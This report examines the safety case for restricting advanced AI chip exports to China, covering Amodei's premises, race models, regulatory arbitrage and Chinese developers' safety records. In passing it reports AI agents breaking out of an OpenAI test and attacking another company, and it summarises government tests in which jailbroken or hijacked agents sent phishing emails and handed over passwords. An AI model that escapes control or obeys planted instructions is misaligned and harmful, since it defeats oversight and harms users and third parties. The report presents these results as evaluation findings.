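# States outside agreed AI safety standards, and the case for restricting advanced AI chips

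## The argument for restricting chips, and what it assumes

Advanced AI chips are the data-centre processors that developers use to train and run large AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to sell the most powerful of them to China, and it also restricts sales of the machines used to make them. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review article critical of the policy, traces it to a speech that autumn in which Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, tied advanced computing to national security.

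A later argument for the restrictions is based on safety rather than military concerns. If a group of democracies requires its AI developers to test their models, protect them from theft and sometimes withhold them, a rival state that accepts no such duty could overtake the democracies or release the kind of model they are withholding. Supporters argue that if that state cannot get the chips, the democracies can be careful with less risk of either. The best-known supporter is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models and competes with the developers he wants to slow.

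### Chips, models and licences

A large AI model consists mainly of parameters, or weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. To produce each fragment of a reply, a computer has to multiply and add using many of these numbers. An ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions, one step after another. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time, with very fast memory beside them to keep them supplied with data. Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation such chips supply. Chhabra (2025), who led national security policy at Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that developers gather chips by the hundreds of thousands and would soon do so by the millions.

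Training sets the model's parameters. The chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual one, and adjust the parameters slightly to make the correct word more likely. After trillions of words, the developer gives the model tasks such as programming problems and reinforces successful attempts. Running the model, called inference, doesn't change the parameters, but every answer requires new computation, so the need for chips grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. A chip shortage can therefore lead to a weaker model, or to a good model that few people can use.

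Once training ends, the developer holds the model's parameters as a set of files. It can keep them on its own computers and sell access, which lets it refuse customers, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Or it can publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, including by removing its safeguards. Chinese developers often publish their models, though Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, describes them as increasingly keeping their best ones private.

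Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them. AMD sells competing ones, and Google and Amazon design their own. These firms rely mostly on TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing, and TSMC relies on a handful of equipment suppliers. The hardest machine to replace prints circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells it. China has its own chip industry, and Huawei is its main designer of AI chips, but Chinese factories lack the ultraviolet machines and, according to Anthropic, cannot yet produce the fast memory these chips need in large quantities. Nearly every step that China cannot do itself takes place in the United States or a country friendly to it, so a few governments acting together could hope to cut off the supply.

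Their tool is the export licence. A company that wants to sell a controlled item abroad must first tell the government what it will ship, to whom and for what purpose, and officials can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. The licence requirement amounts to a ban if officials refuse as a matter of policy, but it can also let trade continue under supervision. The Trump administration has used it in both ways. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes the administration as keeping controls on the most advanced chips while being open to sales of a less advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, which Beijing has avoided buying to build up its own industry.

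### Which states the argument concerns

Advocates usually speak of authoritarian states in the plural. Just Security's *Regulation is Not Enough*, an early version of the argument, named Russia and China as states that undermine the rules democracies write for AI, and concluded that democracies must also limit access to the technology itself. Of the two, only China has a developer near the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given time.

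A non-adopter is a state that rejects an agreed AI safety standard, or accepts it but does not enforce it. For now, the argument for restricting chips concerns one possible non-adopter, China. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei ranks China second to the United States in AI and considers it the country most likely to take the lead. Anthropic likewise calls China the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled developers trying to build frontier AI. Other undemocratic governments host large data centres, often built by companies from democracies, and could seize them to run someone else's model. This worries Amodei less, because running a model does not give a state the ability to build a better one. North Korea is more repressive than most states but has no significant AI industry.

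### How Amodei and Anthropic make the case

Amodei wants AI to be built carefully, which takes time, but he also thinks democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states. He argues that if every company in the democratic world slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian states would keep going, because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody could enforce a promise to stop. He therefore proposes denying those states chips and chipmaking machines. He expects this to delay them by only a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips, but democracies could use that time to develop AI more carefully, with ordinary law and industry standards restraining their own companies.

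In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that outside testers examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control over the system, and automation of research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He would base these rules on the way airlines and aircraft makers are regulated. The essay also calls for a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries.

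Anthropic's May paper illustrates the lead it has in mind with two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China gets an ability that appears in an American model in 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States has done little and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Anthropic expects that such a close race would push developers on both sides to release models sooner and with fewer checks, and would make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. It estimated that American models were several months or more ahead at the time of writing, but called such estimates uncertain.

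Amodei's position has since hardened. Early in the year he spoke of a slight moderation in pace. By September, after AI agents had broken out of a test at OpenAI and attacked another company, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he asked for legislation to make them do so, and for safety talks with China while "holding the line on export controls".

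Anthropic has a financial interest in these proposals. It went public two weeks before the November essay, in the largest share offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei is asking everyone to slow down while running the company currently winning the race. The testing rules would bind Anthropic too, but the chip rules would restrict its Chinese rivals, and fewer foreign buyers could leave more chips for American developers. OpenAI, another American developer with much the same interest, also supports the three export-control bills that Amodei endorsed in November. Outside the AI companies, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), written at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also favors a longer American lead to allow more time for managing risks.

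### The six premises

Taken apart, the safety argument rests on six claims.

1. Safety standards cost time or money, which non-adopters save.
2. Some capable states will not adopt the standards.
3. Computing power limits what those states can build.
4. Restrictions reduce the computing power those states get.
5. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, does not make up the loss, or else governments and companies can curb it.
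6. The resulting lead makes AI safer.

The first two assumptions explain why a lead might be necessary. If meeting the standards took no money or time, or if every capable state adopted them, no state would gain by staying outside. Amodei reports that the filters that stop some of Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running those models, which a company could save by dropping the filters. The delays look like a larger burden. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Amodei called this delay very substantial in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wants the law to require a further wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor.

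Amodei allows one exception to premise 2. He doubts most kinds of international agreement on AI, but thinks one against biological weapons might hold, since dictatorships do not want mass bioterrorism either.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 must all hold for the restrictions to produce a lead. Anthropic grants that China has excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but argues that these are of little use without enough chips, and that more chips also allow more experiments, which lead to better methods. Someone who accepts this can still doubt premise 4, because a Chinese developer that is refused a licensed chip can buy a Chinese one, buy a smuggled one, or rent computing power in a third country. Anthropic acknowledges smuggling and renting as gaps and wants the US government to close them. On Chinese chips, Amodei argues that China's chip industry needs years to catch up and that Beijing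 will build up the industry whether or not America sells chips to China. Developers can also get around a chip shortage through distillation, in which they train a model on a stronger model's answers and skip some of the work that produced them. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts, against the American companies' terms, and wants Congress to state plainly that the practice is illegal.

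Premise 6 moves the argument from power to safety. A lead gives a government or company time, which it could use to go faster instead of making models safer. Amodei believes the risk of disaster could fall greatly if researchers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, and used it to make models reliably do what people intend. Slowing down for this work would shrink the lead, and Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes Amodei's own admission that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow. Anthropic also claims that China would negotiate more seriously about safety with a country well ahead of it.

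Amodei and Anthropic also have a reason for the restrictions that does not depend on premise 6. They fear that an authoritarian government with the best AI could make repression at home permanent and dominate other countries. The six premises concern only safety, so a reader could accept either argument and reject the other.

### Who rejects the conclusion

Supporters of selling chips to China deny premise 4. One opinion article, Newsmax's *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026), argues that the restrictions drove Beijing to invest heavily in its own chips. Nvidia, which earns money from such sales, has lobbied for looser rules, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) credits Nvidia's chief executive with part of the easing under President Trump.

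China's commerce ministry rejects premise 6. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that America seeks technological hegemony. The researchers in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report by the state newspaper Global Times, also reject the premise and hold that safety depends on cooperation between the major AI powers.

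Some of the people most worried about AI deny premise 6 for nearly the opposite reason. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that safety requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead could cover, and so probably requires a deal with China. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think that slowing the development of AI too powerful for humans to control is not enough, and their bill, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, would ban it.

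A last group doubts how much premise 1 matters but does not necessarily oppose chip controls. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers advance partly by following American ones, so an American slowdown would slow them too.

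## How a state outside a safety standard can undercut it

The first premise is that meeting safety standards takes time or money. It doesn't specify how much, or what a state that hasn't adopted them could do with the time or money it saves.

### Regulatory arbitrage in law and finance

Lawyers call it regulatory arbitrage when someone profits from the difference between strict and lax rules. Arbitrage is a trading term for buying something in one market and selling it for more in another. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces the phrase "regulatory arbitrage" to discussions of offshore finance in the era of deregulation, and objects that writers now apply it to almost any avoidance of the law.

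Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, collects some narrower definitions of regulatory arbitrage. Frank Partnoy, writing about financial derivatives, defined it as transactions designed to cut costs or make profits from differences between laws. Victor Fleischer defined it as structuring a deal so that its legal treatment departs from its economic substance. In his example, a company would be better governed under Delaware law but registers in Bermuda to pay less tax, while its actual business stays the same.

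Technology companies can put themselves under weaker rules without moving much. Before the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms to make its American headquarters, which faced weaker privacy rules, responsible for the data of 1.5 billion users previously handled by its Irish office. An AI developer might likewise train its models through a subsidiary abroad. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may take their work to another, but it gives no example of a developer that has done so.

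Pollman asks why companies don't exploit the many differences between laws more often. She answers that a company that moves to escape one rule must also accept the rest of the new country's laws, and may lose investors, skilled staff or its reputation. An American developer that moved to China to avoid a safety test would lose far more than it gained.

### Four ways a standard can lose its effect

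Warnings about arbitrage in AI tend to mix four things, and chip restrictions would affect some more than others. Only relocation, in which a developer moves to a laxer country or routes its training through one, fits the legal definitions of arbitrage. The restrictions discourage moves to the countries they cover, because the developer would lack a supply of chips there. They do not discourage moves to a lax country that can still buy chips.

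Developers in a state that has not adopted the standard can also advance while their foreign rivals wait for test results. No one relocates, so this is competition under unequal rules rather than arbitrage in Partnoy's sense. It is the main worry about China, and chip restrictions directly address it, because a shortage of computing power would slow Chinese developers whatever rules they followed.

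Harm can cross a border even if the non-adopter never catches up. Suppose the adopters decide that a model is too dangerous to release. A developer in a non-adopting state that is seven months behind could build an equivalent seven months later and publish its weights, and criminals in the adopting countries could then download it. Restricting the developer's access to chips might delay the release and give the adopters more time to repair vulnerable software or prepare other defenses, but export rules cannot recall a model that people have already copied. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that because such risks are so large, their governance must extend beyond one coalition. It calls for the United Nations to start work on verifying what developers do, and for a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems.

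Finally, fear of any of these can lead to a race to the bottom, in which the adopters weaken their rules or never pass them. Chip restrictions could affect this only indirectly, by persuading officials that strict rules would not put their country at a serious disadvantage. They would not help if officials feared losing business to another democracy.

### Governments that compete over AI rules

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold analyze this competition as a game in which governments and companies respond to each other's moves. Within one country, the government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates this or steps up enforcement. A company that finds the rules too burdensome can also leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China rather than obey its censorship laws.

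Governments also compete for AI companies and investment, and companies can play one government off against another. If a government tolerates differences between national rules, companies exploit them. If it insists on its own rules regardless, companies must build separate products for separate markets or stay away, and everyone loses some of the savings of scale. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to act independently on what they consider vital, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate selectively with countries that have similar interests. Their full article, *AI regulation* (2025), supports this with cases from competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing, so the argument rests more on analogy than on findings about AI.

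Lancieri and colleagues' leading example of a government loosening its rules is the United States. In January 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that rescinded several of the previous administration's safety and transparency measures. Lancieri and colleagues read the order as a turn toward the commercial interests of American AI companies, and as an invitation to companies elsewhere to move to a more permissive country. On their reading, the country loosening its safety rules is also the one that sets the chip rules, and restricting chip sales to China would not make American safety rules stricter.

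Lobbyists do appeal to fear of China. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, from a Washington think tank, argues that American allies should go easier on American technology companies because Chinese ones bear no comparable burden at home. It reports that Meta's engineers spent 590,000 hours complying with the European Union's Digital Markets Act, the equivalent of 355 people working for a year. But that law concerns competition between online platforms, so the figure is weak evidence of how much work it takes to test an AI model for dangerous abilities.

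### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the fear of being overtaken mathematically. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

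In the model, each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability counts for more than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

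If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams has the same chance of winning. Each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams mean less caution, because a team's carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them. The table applies the formulas to the case μ = 1, where dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

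| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The danger is lowest in every case when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In the bottom row, where enmity is lower, the danger is also lower when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

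The right-hand column is closest to the argument about chips, because there the leader knows how far ahead it is. The leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, and a 30% chance of success is worth 0.3 to it. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is also worth 0.3, so it has no reason to cut. If the leader chose any higher level of safety, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake.

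Under this formula, a leader with a longer lead is more cautious, as Amodei hopes. But chip restrictions might also increase enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to reduce it. If the restrictions raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a standard that binds only one side, but its effect can be worked out from their payoffs. Suppose enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.4. With no standard, the leader takes 0.4 of full precautions and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a law requires complete safety of the leader alone, the second team can win with safety just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to about 40%. The world is safer although the leader loses the race, but at that level of enmity the leader would count its rival's success as a disaster anyway.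 If the lead is 0.7, the same law raises the risk from 30% to about 70%, because the second team must keep its safety below 0.3 to win. The second team gives up and leaves a fully careful leader in front only when the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

The model assumes that safety subtracts from speed, so its results are not evidence for premise 1. It also assumes a single winner and the same enmity for every team, and it uses no data. It is useful for showing that a one-sided standard can raise or lower the danger, depending on how close the rival is and how much the two sides fear each other's success.

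### How much delay a lead can absorb

The same problem is easier to judge in months. Suppose the adopters' best developer is seven months ahead of the non-adopter's, both would advance at the same rate without the standard, and the trailing developer ignores the standard and learns nothing from the leader. The seven-month gap is illustrative, as estimates of the real one vary.

If the leader starts seven months ahead of a non-adopter, a three-month test that stops all the leader's work cuts the lead to four months. Rules that slow the leader by 20% shrink its lead by 0.2 months every month, so the lead is gone in 35 months (7 ÷ 0.2). A twelve-month pause erases the lead after seven months and leaves the non-adopter five months ahead by the end.

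How much a safety test erodes the adopter's lead depends largely on whether the delays accumulate. If a test delays only the release of a finished model while work on the next one continues, each model comes out three months late, and the lead in released models stays at four months. If the test also delays the next model, the developer loses another three months with every generation, and the non-adopter is ahead by the third. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, and this delay would also accumulate. Over three generations it could total six to nine months, or less if the developer kept working with its older model during the wait.

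The assumption that the non-adopter learns nothing from the leader is doubtful. If Chinese developers advance partly by following American ones, as ChinaTalk argues, rules that slow the leader by 20% might slow the follower by 10%. The lead would then last 70 months instead of 35.

Actual delays have so far been short. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the US government issued an export-control directive against two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and withdrew it in less than three weeks. If the directive had stopped all of Anthropic's development, it would have used up less than one of the seven months. Anthropic's voluntary postponement of at least six weeks would use up about a month and a half.

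A seven-month lead therefore leaves time for one or two tests of this length, but not for a long pause or a permanent slowdown. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would leave time for much more.

### Reasons to doubt the cost

How much a standard slows developers depends heavily on its design. Testing takes staff and computing power, but it delays progress little if a developer tests a model before training ends, or tests the finished model while preparing the next. In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei draws on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy. He thinks that under a rigid list of requirements, those that hardly matter could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. He adds that compatible rules across the coalition would lighten the burden on companies. These points suggest that adopters could avoid some of the delay they fear by writing better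 standards, without restricting anyone's chips.

Safer products may also sell better. A bank or hospital has reason to pay more for a tested model, and United Nations University expects countries to hesitate over AI systems from places whose rules they do not trust. But buyers also care about price and performance. ITIF cites a RAND study which found that the global market share of Chinese language models rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, with the largest gains in developing countries. Those customers did not insist on American standards, but the increase does not show that American safety rules drove them away, because Washington was repealing its measures in the month R1 was released.

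A third possibility is that the adopters' rules spread on their own. When a government with a large market sets a strict requirement, companies may prefer to meet it everywhere rather than make two versions of a product. Scholars call this the Brussels effect because the European Union's rules often spread this way. For example, Apple moved its phones to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. A non-adopter's developers would then follow the standard to keep their foreign customers, whatever their own government required.

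Lancieri and colleagues doubt that a large market's AI rules will spread to the rest of the world by themselves, at least in the short to medium term. Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided releasing some AI products in Europe instead of changing them for the whole world. The threat of being shut out of a coalition's market is also weaker against a developer that gives its model away to anonymous downloaders, because it has less to lose there. Governments could add trade measures, including conditions on access to chips, but the rules would then spread through deliberate policy instead of by themselves.

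### What pollution rules show

Some countries have regulated pollution more strictly than others since the 1970s, and economists have studied the effects for much of that time. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict rules raise costs and so drive dirty industries, or their sales, to countries with lax rules. Under the rival Porter hypothesis, strict rules push companies to innovate in ways that recover the cost.

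Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, reviewed the research and found that regulation had real but small effects on competitiveness, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Their own study of 42 countries found that a 10% wider gap in energy prices between two trading partners raised imports between them by only 0.2%. Other factors, such as transport, raw materials and skilled labor, affected trade far more. They also found that regulation leads to cleaner technology, but that the benefits do not cover what the regulated companies spend. This is a reason to doubt that an AI safety standard would pay for itself.

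The effects were small partly because the costs were small. American manufacturers spent an average of 0.4% of their turnover on environmental compliance in 2005, and steelmakers, paper mills and oil refineries spent about 1%. Amodei estimates that safety filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. That is a share of running costs, not turnover, so the figures are not directly comparable, but AI developers' compliance costs are not obviously lower than those of manufacturers.

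Some industries may also move more easily than averages suggest. Most comparisons of American states found that environmental rules made no difference to where companies built factories. But within New York State, counties under stricter air-pollution rules drew nearly 63% fewer relocating plants than other counties. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that rules matter more over short distances because little else differs. An AI developer choosing between two friendly democracies with similar laws, talent and access to chips may be in much the same position, unlike one choosing between California and Beijing.

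Later research has not settled the question. Chiappini and Gerard (2025), in *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments*, compared the stock of foreign investment in more than 100 countries from 2001 to 2018 and found more of it where environmental rules were weaker, especially in emerging economies. Investment responded more to the laws and treaties a government had adopted than to how well it limited emissions. If AI companies behave the same way, a state could deter them just by signing a safety standard, before anyone knew how strictly the state would enforce it.

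In *Environmental regulation and FDI*, Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix (2026) looked at 79,696 manufacturing investments and measured the strictness of environmental rules by asking business executives. They found no consistent effect across all industries combined. In dirty industries, stricter rules in rich countries were associated with more investment in poorer ones, while companies in clean industries were more likely to build new plants in countries with strict rules. The OECD's *Global value chains, environmental policies, and the Pollution Haven hypothesis* similarly reports that unequal rules leave total trade unchanged but shift dirty production slightly toward the laxer country.

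The record is fairly reassuring about relocation, except where a company could get nearly everything else it needs in the country with laxer rules. It is less reassuring about competition from a non-adopter's own firms. A small average effect across thousands of factories adds only a little pollution, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and a modest saving of time could decide which of them is ahead. The pollution studies offer almost no guidance on the release of dangerous open-weight models, because anyone can copy a released model for free, which isn't true of a factory.

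There is little sign of a general race to the bottom either. *The Environment and Globalization* (Frankel 2003) surveyed the statistical evidence and found little to suggest that openness to trade undermines national environmental rules. Such studies can more easily detect a rule that a government relaxed than one it never dared to propose, and most of the AI safety rules Amodei wants are still proposals.

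## Whether China disregards AI safety standards

Premise 2 is that some capable states will not adopt the standards. China is the only such state near the frontier, so the premise depends on what China does. But China has had no chance to refuse the mandatory testing that Amodei proposes, because no group of democracies has yet agreed on it. Existing standards are a mixture of European law, voluntary pledges and companies' own rules.

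### The standards that existed in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding international standard. It applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, including Chinese and American developers, and requires those with the most capable models to assess and reduce the most serious risks.

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but a 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a June 2026 executive order that began to set up voluntary, classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The federal government has still sometimes used export law to hold back a model, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's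 Sol model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. No Chinese company is among them.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, also voluntary, dates from November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it, but the United States and China did not. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

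Developers also set standards for themselves. A safety framework is a company's published account of the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds one. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of developers, including Z.ai of China (then called Zhipu) and Mistral of France, promised to publish such frameworks.

| Standard | Binding? | Who accepts it or falls under it | Who stands outside |
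|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Developers offering models in the EU | Developers that stay out of the EU market |
| White House Accord | No | Six American companies | All Chinese and European developers |
| Paris Call | No | Six countries and ten companies | The United States, China, Google, Meta |
| Seoul commitments | No | Developers including OpenAI, Mistral and Z.ai | DeepSeek |
| China's generative AI rules | Yes | Developers serving the public in China | Developers that stay out of the Chinese market |

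The charge that China disregards AI safety standards can mean different things. China did not sign the Paris Call, but neither did the United States. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance in the rest of the world was patchy. The Chinese government enforces strict AI rules at home, though they deal mostly with dangers other than the ones Amodei has in mind.

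### What Chinese developers publish about safety

Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 paper that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers published any safety evaluation results in 2025, and that none published results on whether its models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic competes with these developers, and its count doesn't distinguish those that ran tests and kept the results private from those that ran none.

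DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim found no mention of safety testing in the document published with the model. He acknowledged that DeepSeek might have tested V3.2 without saying so, and he thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. But he considered skipping the tests extremely irresponsible, because a developer needs to know whether a model is dangerous before publishing its weights.

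The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, made a broader comparison. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, sorted it into 37 indicators, and asked seven outside experts, one based in Beijing, to grade each company in six areas. The table gives the overall grades and the grades in three of the six areas. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities, and "current harms" includes privacy, resistance to misuse and the handling of incidents.

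| Company | Home country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | China | D− | F | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | F | D− | C− |
| xAI | United States | F | D− | D | F |
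| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies do badly on testing for dangerous abilities, and none has published a safety framework. The experts attributed the marks the companies did earn largely to Chinese regulation. They described leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance as "complete passivity". But Z.ai and Alibaba finished above xAI, and Mistral came last although it is based in the EU and signed the Seoul commitments.

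These grades depend heavily on how open a company is. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to do so. Another is whether the company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. A company that took careful precautions but kept them private would score poorly.

The index also reports that four leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to stop unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make stopping conditional on what competitors do. This looks like a small race to the bottom among companies, and it is hard to blame on China in particular, since each of these developers also has close rivals at home.

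### How Chinese models respond to harmful requests

Testers can also give a model harmful requests and count how often it helps. The best-known results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluator. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. The department also decides on chip export licences.

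In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get a model past its refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, carrying out tasks on a user's behalf. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow hostile instructions planted for them to find. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords.

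The gap is too large to dismiss, though the presentation was partisan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and credited the president's policy. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights instead of using the company's own service, so the tests would have missed any filters that DeepSeek applies to its customers. But someone planning a crime could also download the weights, so CAISI tested the models in a form that such a person could use.

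Results for 2026 models are more mixed. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot, failed to refuse CBRN-related requests far more often than leading American models. Three months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favorable. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

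CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, first directly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. The model refused most of them both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. But the model's refusals seemed to depend on wording. It never refused in ten tasks that had no openly malicious purpose but involved building working attacks on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

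The same month, the British government's AI Security Institute joined CAISI in testing Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how K3 would perform against well-protected targets, but the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days.

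These comparisons mix up how carefully a developer trained its model with how it released it. CAISI tested the American models for refusals through their makers' services, with extra filters switched on, but tested GLM-5.2 from its weights alone, which explains part of the difference. But users can strip the refusals from any open-weight model, Chinese or American, so GLM-5.2's results understate how easily someone could misuse it. For the argument about chips, the decision to release weights matters more than the refusal rate. What matters most is whether a developer tests for dangerous abilities before releasing a model and would hold it back if it found them.

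### What Chinese law covers

China regulates AI more heavily at the national level than the United States does. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes the main rules. Since 2023, a developer that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to ensure that the service reflects "core socialist values" and enter it in a public registry before launch. Wong and Fedasiuk work at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and want the United States to compete harder over AI rules abroad.

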